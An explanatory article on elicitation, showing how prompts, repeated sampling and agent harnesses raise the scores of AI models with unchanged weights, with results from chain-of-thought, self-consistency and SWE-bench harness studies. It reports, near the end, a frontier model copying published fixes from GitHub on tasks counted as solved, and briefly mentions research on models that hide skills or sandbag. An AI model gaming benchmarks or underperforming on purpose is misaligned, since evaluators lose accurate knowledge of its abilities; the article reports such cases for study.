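# How far AI systems improve without further training: prompting, agent harnesses and elicitation

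## What a gain without training is

Elicitation is the practice of getting better performance from an AI model that has already finished training. A language model often scores higher on a test when users ask it to reason step by step before answering, give it a calculator or a command line, or let it make several attempts or work for longer. None of this alters the model. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper that tests elicitation methods on models with deliberately concealed skills, reports that researchers have brought out latent abilities in many cases, sometimes long after a model's release.

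### Weights, tokens and training runs

A language model is a network of simple computing units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly the units affect one another, and they largely determine the model's output for a given input.

Training is the search for good weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, describes it as a series of stages. Pretraining comes first and takes the most computation. Developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" that has learned a broad range of patterns. In post-training, developers may fine-tune the base model by continuing to train it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces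 answers and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. All of these stages count as training because they change the weights.

Inference happens after training, whenever somebody uses the model. The user supplies a prompt, usually a piece of text, and software splits it into tokens, units that are often only part of a word. The model then generates its answer one token at a time. It uses the prompt and the answer so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the answer and repeats the step.

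The model usually picks each token with some randomness, so the same prompt can give a wrong answer one time and a right one the next, and trying again can help. Each token also takes computation. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of working before its answer writes roughly a hundred times as much as one that answers in ten. The computation used each time a model is run is called inference compute.

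A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. A benchmark score depends on both the model and the way it is run, though people tend to quote scores as though they described the model alone. Bengio and colleagues give a simple example of a gain without training, in which models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step.

### Where elicitation stops and training starts

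In the strict sense, elicitation means getting a model with fixed weights to show more of what it can do by changing its input, tools, harness or budget. The harness, called a "scaffold" in older papers, is the program around the model that supplies its tools, manages its context and determines when to stop. Repeated sampling counts as elicitation, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do not, because they change the weights.

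Many researchers use a broader definition of elicitation that includes some training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, gives carefully crafted prompts and external tool access as examples of elicitation, which broadly fits the strict sense. But METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, tells evaluators in its elicitation guidelines to perform at least basic fine-tuning as well, because a thief who steals a model's weights can fine-tune them, and a safety evaluator who leaves fine-tuning out may underestimate the danger. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) counts both methods that change only the model's input and methods that retrain it as elicitation, but puts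 them in separate groups.

The best-known survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), uses an even broader category. It coined the term "post-training enhancements" for anything that improves a model after its initial training. Its examples range from asking a model to think step by step, which leaves the weights unchanged, to Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer's gain therefore doesn't come from tools alone, although Davidson and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning took only about 0.1% of the computation of pretraining. The word "expensive" in the title matters, because much of what the survey covers is retraining that takes little computation.

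An old experiment gives some idea of how misleading it can be to pool gains from training with gains from other methods. In a companion report to its guidelines, METR (2024) tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, research and question answering, with up to 500,000 tokens per task. The base model, in a simple harness, succeeded on about 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 release, which had the same pretraining but much more post-training by OpenAI, reached about 30% in the same harness. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight candidate actions at every step, which raised the success rate to 38%. If all of these changes are pooled as "post-training enhancement", they take GPT-4 from 5% to 38%. By METR's figures, however, OpenAI's training accounts for 26 percentage points of that gain and METR's own work for 8,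 a difference that was not statistically significant.

METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so 5% is probably too low a starting point and 26 points too large a gain. Even the 8-point gain involved some training, because the model that picked the actions was itself a fine-tuned copy, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings. When a harness contains trained parts, that training has to be counted too.

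A deeper objection to drawing the line at the weights is that fine-tuning sometimes teaches a model nothing new. A few examples may be enough to bring out a skill that pretraining had already put there, and it seems odd to file that with pretraining rather than with a good prompt. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that the usual measures cannot cleanly tell the two situations apart. Accuracy goes up in both, and a hidden skill and a missing one can look identical at the start. They propose to measure how much usable information a fine-tuning run writes into the weights:

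EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Excess description length (EDL) is the sum of ℓᵢ − L over the training examples. ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th example just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Loss measures how badly the model predicted the right answer, and can be expressed in bits. If a model trains on four examples with losses of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and its final loss on new examples is 0.5, the sum is 2.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0, so the model absorbed 3 bits. Random labels give a value near zero, because nothing in them helps with new examples. Surfacing a skill the model already has should take only a small amount of information, less than teaching it a new one.

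This is a sensible way to think about fine-tuning, but it makes the difference between eliciting and teaching a matter of degree, so someone would have to choose a cut-off. Anyone with access to the model can answer yes or no to whether the weights changed. That is also the right question for forecasting what happens when training runs stop growing or stop altogether.

"Reasoning systems" are an awkward case for this distinction, and the most important one today. Bengio and colleagues attribute much recent progress to these systems, which write out a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning) before they answer. Part of that gain comes from letting the model run for longer, which is elicitation. Another part comes from training, because developers used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, which made the longer runs useful.

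### Three different costs

Claims that these gains are cheap usually run together three costs that different people pay at different times.

Training the model is the largest single expense. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computation for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million, and project that the next generation will cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

Discovering a technique takes mostly labour. Somebody has to think of the prompt or build the harness, then test it, and most ideas presumably fail. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out this labour. METR's guide to evaluating autonomous AI gives a rough idea of the amount. METR hopes that a small, experienced team can do its recommended level of elicitation within a month, but warns that the work is still labour-intensive.

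A technique can also add to the cost of every use. By the survey's estimates, many techniques add nothing, but a chain of thought makes each answer about 10 times as expensive, and having a trained model rate 100 candidate solutions and submit the best makes it about 200 times as expensive. The increase hardly matters for a single demonstration, but it may determine whether a company answering millions of requests a day can use the technique at all.

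The three are easy to confuse. Epoch AI, a research institute that took part in the survey, wrote in a web summary that the gains equalled those from training with 5 to 20 times more computation (the "compute-equivalent gain"), at less than 1% of the cost. That percentage is the one-off computation for fine-tuning as a share of pretraining, and 1% of a $500 million run is $5 million. It excludes the researchers' time and the extra expense per answer, which Epoch AI says later in the summary can rise about a hundredfold.

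A cheap technique still depends on a model that was expensive to train. Davidson and colleagues note that many enhancements only become effective once a model is sufficiently large, and that step-by-step prompting typically helps larger models more. Typing "think step by step" costs the user nothing, but it draws on a training run that somebody else has already paid for. The prompt's low price is therefore no evidence that the same ability could have been obtained without that run.

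### What "used up" can mean

If elicitation brings out something already present in the weights, it is natural to ask how much is there and whether it runs out. That requires a definition. The elicitable capability of a model is the best performance anyone could reach from its fixed weights with a stated set of tools and a stated budget. In symbols:

E(w, T, B) = the maximum of S(w, h) over all h

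Here w stands for the model's weights, S for the score on a set of tasks, and h for any way of running the model that uses only the tools T and stays within the budget B.

A definition of capability has to specify the budget. Ordinary sampling gives every token some probability, however small, so a model with unlimited attempts will eventually write any solution of finite length, if only by luck. Without a budget, almost any model could therefore do almost any task that has a reliable automatic check, and the idea of capability would be useless. The definition also has to specify the tools, because if one of them is another, stronger model, a high score is little evidence of what the weaker one can do.

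Nobody observes E directly, because an experiment tries only a handful of prompts and harnesses, and the best result gives a lower bound. METR acknowledges in its guidelines that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve, so it sorts failures by how easily they could be fixed. If a model submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left, the failure is "spurious", and the evaluator should fix the problem or count the run as a success. A failure is "real" if the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, for example. Sorting failures this way helps, but METR had not tested whether the categories are valid, and it acknowledges that some "real" failures may occur because nobody has yet managed to build the right tools.

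Recent measurements show how much an evaluator's conclusion about whether a model can still improve depends on the token budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, raising the budget from about 16 million to 30 million tokens per attempt added 0.3 percentage points. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on average, although this figure is rough because it rests on only 12 problems and has a margin of ±11.0. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens might have reported, probably wrongly, that the models could do no better in mathematics.

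A plateau in one direction doesn't rule out gains in another. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. Letting the models submit more than one answer raised the share of successful attempts by 14 points on a pass-or-fail version of the score. Some of that 14-point gain reflects hindsight, because the scoring credited the best answer in each attempt and the models often moved from a good answer to a worse one. The claim that these models have plateaued on HealthBench is therefore true of longer runs but doubtful for repeated submissions. A claim that a model's elicitable capability is used up can't be checked unless it specifies the model's tools, budget and rules for submitting answers.

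### How large, and for how long

This raises the questions of how large the gains from elicitation are compared with the gains from training, and how long gains from elicitation could continue if better-trained models stopped arriving.

Gains without training matter because training compute may not keep growing as it has. Bengio and colleagues report that the computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and warn that this growth would slow substantially if the investment failed to pay for itself. Progress would then depend more on better methods, and elicitation is the part of those methods that needs no training run. Forecasters who build growth models of AI progress therefore have to assume how much elicitation can add. If it draws on a fixed stock of hidden ability, it gives a single boost. If people (or AI systems) can keep finding techniques that work on the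 same weights, it could sustain progress for years. It also matters whether training runs stop getting bigger or stop altogether. If they only stop getting bigger, developers can still train new models at the old scale and build last year's best prompts and harnesses into them, which they couldn't do if training stopped.

The evidence comes from quite different kinds of work. The most direct experiments hold a model's weights fixed and vary the prompt, the harness or the number of attempts. Leaderboard records are harder to interpret, since a winning system may combine several changes. Other researchers convert gains into equivalent training compute, calculate their cost per use, or compare them with the gains from reinforcement learning. The evidence also includes some mathematical theory about what extra steps can add to a fixed model, repeated tests of the same technique on successive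 generations of models, automated searches for better prompts and harnesses, and the growth models.

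## Experiments with prompts on unchanged models

The simplest way to measure elicitation is to give one model the same questions twice and change only the prompt. If the score moves by more than chance would explain, the prompt caused it. Researchers ran the founding experiments of this kind between 2020 and 2022. Their models and scores are long out of date, but the experiments established that a model can score far below what its weights allow because of how it was prompted.

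### Solved examples and scratchpads

Few-shot prompting is the oldest of these techniques. The user puts several solved examples of a task into the prompt, adds a new case, and lets the model continue the pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (individual weights). The "zero-shot" prompt only described the task, the "one-shot" prompt added one solved example, and the "few-shot" prompt added as many as would fit, usually between 10 and 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that GPT-3 had to answer from memory, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with the few-shot prompt.

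These gains are modest, and it isn't obvious what the examples do. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. For trivia, recognition seems likelier, because solved questions about other subjects can only show the model what sort of answer to give, not supply the missing facts.

Examples alone did much less for problems that take several steps of calculation. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Show Your Work* that this was partly because a model has to produce its answer in one pass, with a fixed amount of computation, however hard the problem is. They had the model write out intermediate results as text, in a "scratchpad", before answering. After seeing four worked examples of evaluating a polynomial (for instance, −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1), a model with 137 billion parameters got 20.1%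 of new polynomials right with the scratchpad and 8.8% without it.

Most of the scratchpad experiments involved fine-tuning, so they don't count as elicitation in the strict sense, but one directly compares prompting with a small training run. The task was to predict the output of short, artificial Python programs. With a few examples in the prompt and no scratchpad, the model got 11% right. Fine-tuning it on 400 programs, still without a scratchpad, raised that to 20%. Adding the scratchpad to the prompt without fine-tuning raised it to 26.5%, and doing both raised it to 41.5%. On this task, writing out the steps helped more than fine-tuning, and combining the two helped most.

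Nye and colleagues got the 26.5% score only after changing the scoring rule to accept a wrong variable name, which the model kept writing on the last line of its working. Under the original rule, the score was roughly zero. The change seems reasonable, since the value was what mattered, but it shows how easily a formatting rule can hide an ability or, if chosen less carefully, make a model appear to have one it lacks.

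### One problem, prompted two ways

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, dropped the fine-tuning altogether. They took ordinary few-shot prompts and added working, in plain English, to each solved example. Here is their illustration in shortened form:

| | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Solved example: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have? | 11 | 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11 |
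| New question: a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many are left? | Model answers 27 | Model writes 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9 |

The working helps because of the way a model generates text. To write "9" straight after the question, the model would have to do the subtraction and the addition in a single pass. With the working in place it never faces that problem. After "23 − 20 =" it only has to predict the result of one subtraction. That result then stands in the text, where the model can read it like any other part of its input, and after "3 + 6 =" the next prediction is again one easy sum. A longer problem gets more steps and therefore more computation. (There are also theorems about how much computing power the extra steps add.)

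The main test was GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems. The team gave most prominence to the result from PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM 540B solved 17.9% of the problems when the prompt contained eight solved examples that gave only the answers, and 56.9% when the same examples also showed the working. The previous record was 55%, set by a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on this kind of problem, with a second trained model to check its solutions. Two OpenAI models gained about as much as PaLM. GPT-3 rose from 15.6% to 46.9%, and Codex, a model for programming, rose from 19.7% to 63.1%.

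Wei and colleagues also tested some rival explanations using LaMDA 137B, an older Google model that scored 6.5% on GSM8K with answers only and 14.3% with chains of thought. To test whether the benefit came purely from extra computation, they had the model write a row of dots before answering, and it scored 6.4%. To test whether the worked examples merely helped the model access relevant knowledge, they placed the working after the answer, and it scored 6.1%. Writing only an equation before the answer gave 5.4%, although equations did help on easier benchmarks where one or two steps were enough. The benefit on GSM8K therefore depended on the model writing meaningful steps before the answer.

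In arithmetic, three people independently wrote out the working for the examples, and all three versions beat the baseline by a wide margin. Other tasks were more sensitive to the wording. In one puzzle, the model had to track whether a coin was heads up after a series of people had flipped it or left it alone. LaMDA scored 99.6% with one person's examples and 71.4% with another's, against about 50% (pure guessing) with answers only. When the team tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two members failed to write a prompt that worked, and then a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Without the third attempt, it would have been natural to conclude that the model couldn't do the task. A measured score is therefore only a lower bound on what a model can do with better prompting, a point Wei and colleagues make about standard prompting.

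### Only large models gained

Chain-of-thought prompting did nothing for small models. Google had trained PaLM in three sizes, and the GSM8K scores looked like this:

| Size of PaLM | Answers only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The smaller models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense. Wei and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning lowered the score for most models below about 10 billion parameters.

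This makes it hard to say how much of the progress came from the prompt. The largest PaLM with a chain of thought scores 52 points higher than the smallest with answers only. If we enlarge the model first and then change the prompt, size accounts for 13 of those points and the prompt for 39. If we change the prompt first, the prompt accounts for −0.8 points and size for 52.8. Both calculations are correct because most of the gain comes from the combination, so any claim about how much prompting contributed has to specify the model. Davidson and colleagues' estimate that a chain of thought was equivalent to more than a ninefold increase in training compute on many benchmarks also depends on the model, since they calculated it at the model sizes used in the original experiments.

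### "Let's think step by step"

Eight worked examples could have taught the model how to do word problems. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the examples and added one sentence after the question, "Let's think step by step". Once the model had written its working, they fed the question and the working back to it with a second prompt, such as "Therefore, the answer is", to get an answer they could score.

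The main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The added sentence contains no arithmetic and no worked example, so the ability to solve these problems must already have been in the weights. I think few results from this period demonstrate hidden ability better.

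The wording mattered a good deal. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 sentences on MultiArith. "First," did almost as well as the original at 77.3%, while "Let's think" reached only 57.5%. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly below the score with no added sentence, and asking the model to think step by step but reach a wrong answer gave 18.7%. So an added sentence helped only when it got the model to write out its reasoning.

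A gain also depends on the baseline, and here the early work had some gaps. Wei and colleagues had not reported how their models did with no examples at all. Kojima and colleagues filled this in for text-davinci-002 on MultiArith:

| Prompt | Answer only | With working |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| Eight examples | 33.8% | 93.0% |

Depending on the starting point, eight worked examples are therefore worth 59 points or 75.

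The problem is worse on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge. The step-by-step sentence seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But a coin toss would get about half of these questions right, so 12.7% can't be a measure of what the model knew. Presumably it often failed to give a yes or a no that the scoring could read. When the team asked for the answer with a plainer phrase, "The answer is", the gain disappeared: the baseline rose to 54.3%, and the step-by-step score was 52.3%. The same check hardly changed the results on MultiArith, where the step-by-step sentence still raised accuracy from 22.7% to 79.3%, so the arithmetic result is solid. Holding the weights fixed ensures that the prompt caused the difference, but the baseline prompt may still be unfair.

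### Voting over many answers

All the chain-of-thought scores so far come from a single answer per problem, for which the model took the most probable token at every step. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, let the model choose its tokens with some randomness instead, collected 40 chains of thought for each problem, and took the most common final answer. The method ignores the working when it counts the votes:

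chosen answer = the answer a for which the number of samples with aᵢ = a is largest

Here aᵢ is the final answer of the i-th sample. In one example from the paper, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. PaLM 540B's single most probable chain left out the last 15 miles and gave 40. Two of the sampled chains reached the right answer, 25, by different routes. The idea is that correct chains all reach the same answer, while wrong answers tend to vary.

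With this method PaLM 540B reached 74.4% on GSM8K. That completes its progress on a single benchmark with no change to its weights:

| Method | Chains per problem | GSM8K score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight examples, answers only | 0 | 17.9% | Wei and colleagues |
| Eight examples with working | 1 | 56.9% | Wei and colleagues |
| Examples with working, majority vote | 40 | 74.4% | Wang and colleagues |

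Wang and colleagues got 56.5% for the middle row in their own run, so they report a gain of 17.9 points. With no examples in the prompt, PaLM 540B scored 12.5%, 43.0% and 70.1% at the same three stages, according to Kojima and colleagues. The worked examples added 14 points with a single chain but only about 4 after voting, so examples and voting corrected some of the same errors.

Whether voting works on a given problem depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose each sample has a 40% chance of being right and a 10% chance of giving each of six wrong answers. In 40 samples, the right answer gets about 16 votes and each wrong one about 4. Voting therefore raises the model's accuracy on this problem from 40% to about 99%.

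Now suppose the samples are still right 40% of the time, but all the errors land on one wrong answer, which therefore has a 60% chance. With 41 votes (an odd number, to avoid ties) the right answer needs at least 21 and can expect only about 16. Its chance of winning is

P = the sum of C(41, k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6⁴¹⁻ᵏ for k from 21 to 41 ≈ 0.10

where C(41, k) is the number of ways to pick k samples out of 41. A single sample would have been right four times in ten, and the vote is right about one time in ten. Taking more votes would make it worse. Both calculations assume that the samples are independent.

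So voting helps on problems where the right answer is already the model's most common answer and hurts on the others, and a benchmark score reflects the net effect. This is consistent with PaLM 540B gaining 17.9 points on GSM8K, where many wrong answers are possible, but 6.3 on StrategyQA, where only one is. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so this is suggestive at best. Voting also can't help a model that hardly ever finds the right answer. UL2, a public model with 20 billion parameters, scored 0.0% on a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, both with one chain and with 40.

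Forty chains use about 40 times as much computation as one. Wang and colleagues tested whether any 40 answers would work as well, using LaMDA 137B, which got 17.1% on GSM8K with a single chain. They shuffled the order of the examples 40 times, took the most probable chain each time, and held a vote, which gave 19.2%. A vote over 40 randomly sampled chains from one prompt gave 27.7%, so the variety of the chains evidently mattered as well as their number. The gains flattened out quickly, and the team advised users to start with 5 or 10 samples.

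### Where prompting did little

Arithmetic word problems are close to an ideal case for written steps, and most of the headline results come from them. Results from 2022 already suggested that the benefit didn't extend to every task. Chain-of-thought examples lowered GPT-3's score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 79.5% to 73.5%. They also lowered PaLM 540B's score on e-SNLI, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another, from 85.8% to 81.0%. A vote over 40 chains raised PaLM's score to 88.4%, but the comparison is rather generous to voting because the direct method had only one try.

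For *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed the papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, making 1,218 comparisons in all. Chain-of-thought prompts raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as following an algorithm, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on formal logic. On all other tasks combined, the average score was 56.1% without a chain of thought and 56.8% with one. Sprague and colleagues do not count that difference as a success, because the chain of thought also uses more computation.

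They then ran their own tests, with 14 models on 20 benchmarks, and got much the same result. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's response. This is a crude marker, since a model that writes out its working is more likely to produce an equals sign, but the result agrees with the rest of the evidence. There were exceptions on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning, where 59 of the 182 model-benchmark pairs showed a statistically significant gain. Nearly half of those gains were on MMLU and its harder successor, where the benefit was mainly on mathematical questions, but 10 of the 14 models improved on StrategyQA.

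These findings cover mostly short-answer and multiple-choice questions, with hardly any long-range planning, so they can't settle whether written reasoning helps a model that works on a project for hours. They also measure something slightly different from the 2022 experiments. Sprague and colleagues note that by 2024, systems like ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out their reasoning on such problems by default, because developers had trained them to do so without a prompt. To get a baseline, the researchers had to tell these models to answer immediately. Gains as large as 66.9 points on GSM8K therefore show how much better the models did with written steps than without them. Adding "think step by step" to a user's ordinary prompt would have helped far less.

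Sprague and colleagues also tested which part of the work the steps help with. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a Python program, and then compared three ways of getting an answer from it. Models that had to state the answer straight from the plan usually got only a small part of the benefit. Working through the plan step by step did much better, which suggests that the chain of thought mainly helps a model carry out a calculation and keep track of it. But giving the plan to ordinary software, such as a Python interpreter, beat both in most cases. The size of that advantage depends on the arithmetic involved. When Wei and colleagues attached a calculator to PaLM 540B's chains of thought, its GSM8K score rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%, because most of its remaining mistakes were not arithmetic errors.

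## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

The prompt experiments mostly used problems that a model can solve in one reply. Fixing a fault in a large program takes dozens of steps, each depending on the result of the one before, so the model needs a harness to run its commands and return the output. People usually call a model and its harness together an agent. Harness experiments work much like prompt experiments. Researchers run the same weights in two harnesses and compare the scores. The results vary far more between studies than those of the prompt experiments, from almost no change in a model's score to a change of nearly 48 percentage points.

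### How an agent fixes a bug

Suppose a function called "average" crashes when it receives an empty list, and the user wants it to return 0. The harness first sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a description of the available commands. The model produces only text, so it can't open a file or run a program itself. Instead, it writes a short plan and then a command, such as a search for the word "average" in the project's files. The harness picks the command out of the text, runs it on a sealed-off computer, adds the output to the end of the prompt and calls the model again.

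The output shows that the function is in stats.py. The model's next command displays that file. The function divides the total by the number of items, which is zero for an empty list. The model writes an edit that handles this case, then a command to run the project's tests. One test fails because another file relied on the old behaviour, so the model edits that file too and runs the tests again. Once they pass, it writes a command that means "finished", and the harness saves the changes.

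Each call includes the whole history so far, so the text keeps growing. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. When the history gets close to that limit, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the older steps with a summary. Forty steps might shrink to "bug is in stats.py, fix written, one test still fails". If the summary leaves out the failing test, the model may stop before the job is finished.

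*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents and harnesses, divides the harness's work into six parts: observation, context, control, action, state and verification. A bad choice in any of them can make the model fail a task it could otherwise have done. For instance, a search command that returns ten thousand lines may push the bug report out of the context window.

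### From ReAct to mini-SWE-agent

An early version of this loop comes from *ReAct* (2022), which had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions. If A is the set of actions a model can take, ReAct enlarges it to

Â = A ∪ L

where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. A written thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it stays in the context, where it can influence the next action.

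It is doubtful that the thoughts helped in the way ReAct claimed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined its results on planning tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game about household chores. The gains came from solved examples in the prompt that closely resembled the new task, and changing even a few synonyms in those examples affected performance. Mixing reasoning with actions didn't account for the gains, and neither did the content of the thoughts. Some of ReAct's benefit may therefore have been ordinary few-shot prompting. This criticism doesn't undermine the loop of acting and receiving the results, since a model can hardly repair a file without receiving its contents.

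Much of the later work used SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports in public Python projects. The agent must change the code so that hidden tests pass. *SWE-agent* (2024) gave models an "agent-computer interface", a set of commands designed for a language model rather than a human programmer. Guo and colleagues say it provided the first experimental evidence that redesigning this interface can substantially raise a fixed model's SWE-bench score.

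Their figures for WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, suggest how large the early gains could be. GPT-4 completed 14.9% of the tasks in the "model only" condition and 33.0% in its best harness, and GPT-4o went from 13.1% to 54.6%. The results come from different teams, and some of the systems may owe part of their score to retraining. That could include the system with the largest gain, a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters that went from 5.6% to 48.5%.

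*Agentless* (2024) then tested whether the loop was needed by replacing it with a fixed procedure of finding the faulty code, writing a repair, and checking it. The model never chooses what to do next. This harness solved 32% of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, at a cost of $0.70, and beat every open-source agent of the time. Guo and colleagues report that with GPT-4o on another version, SWE-bench Verified, Agentless reached 38.8% and SWE-agent 23.2%. Models of that period apparently did better when the harness set the steps in advance.

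Mini-SWE-agent, the successor to SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python. Its only tool is the command line, and it leaves nearly every decision to the model. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, it solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified, while OpenHands, a much larger harness with its own file editor and web browser, solved 77.6%. So little code was probably enough because developers were by then training models to plan and use tools themselves.

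SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that people had screened for errors, and it was the standard test of coding agents for years. In 2026, OpenAI stopped using it to measure frontier coding ability. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) explain in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that the strongest systems had saturated it by then, and that it was hard to rule out that the answers had appeared in models' training data. Researchers can still use the benchmark to compare two harnesses around the same model, but memorised answers help in either harness and could make the difference look smaller than it is.

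### Gaps in published results

Guo and colleagues list published SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, that range from 33.6% in the worst harness to 53.6% in the best. They also list scores for four Anthropic models in a single harness, SWE-agent with extra tools, which rise from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. On these figures, a better harness added 20 points, compared with 24 for a better model.

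The 20-point gap is probably inflated, because two different models were called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 33.6% entry is dated 20 June 2024. According to a note on the list, the other entries used the version of 22 October 2024, wherever the original source named a version. A June run can't have used October's weights, so the gap likely reflects some further training. The other five harnesses range from 49.0% to 53.6%, a spread of 4.6 points.

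The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project to test agents under uniform conditions, shows even larger gaps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the leaderboard's results on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL Generalist, a general-purpose harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% respectively, and the gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

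With 50 tasks, a 34-point difference is several times larger than chance would normally produce. But it compares a harness built for repairing software with a general-purpose one, and few models were tested in both. The leaderboard data analysed in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) includes 24 models but only 26 model-harness pairings for this benchmark, so just two models had run in both harnesses.

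Guo and colleagues examined a broader sample from the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They found 20 models with entries using at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 points, and the gap was at least 10 points for 14 of the 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores, for instance, ranged from 59.4% to 80.2%. These comparisons are not controlled experiments, because the entries can also differ in prompts, software versions and budgets. The gap also tends to widen as more teams submit entries, even if most harnesses perform about the same.

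A harness can also raise a score by giving the model access to the answers. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published fixes from GitHub, the website that hosts the projects, on 351 tasks counted as solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Internet access is a legitimate tool in ordinary work, but points gained by copying fixes don't measure the model's ability to repair code.

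### Experiments that cross harnesses with models

A crossed experiment runs several models in each of several harnesses on the same tasks, so it can measure both effects at once. Zhang and colleagues ran one with three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their minimal harness did no compaction, didn't retry failed commands and checked nothing. The improved harness shortened the context and retried failures, and the full one also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. Each combination had two runs, with these average scores:

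| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Zhang and colleagues argue from this and the public results that the harness often matters more than the model when tasks are long and the models are similarly capable.

The other crossed experiments mostly used harnesses that people already work with. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested two other models in the same three harnesses on 100 assignments of the kind junior investment bankers do, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet, and ran each combination three times. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on 642 software tasks in mini-SWE-agent,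 OpenCode and a harness called Pi. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on 98 scientific tasks in Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses of Anthropic and OpenAI.

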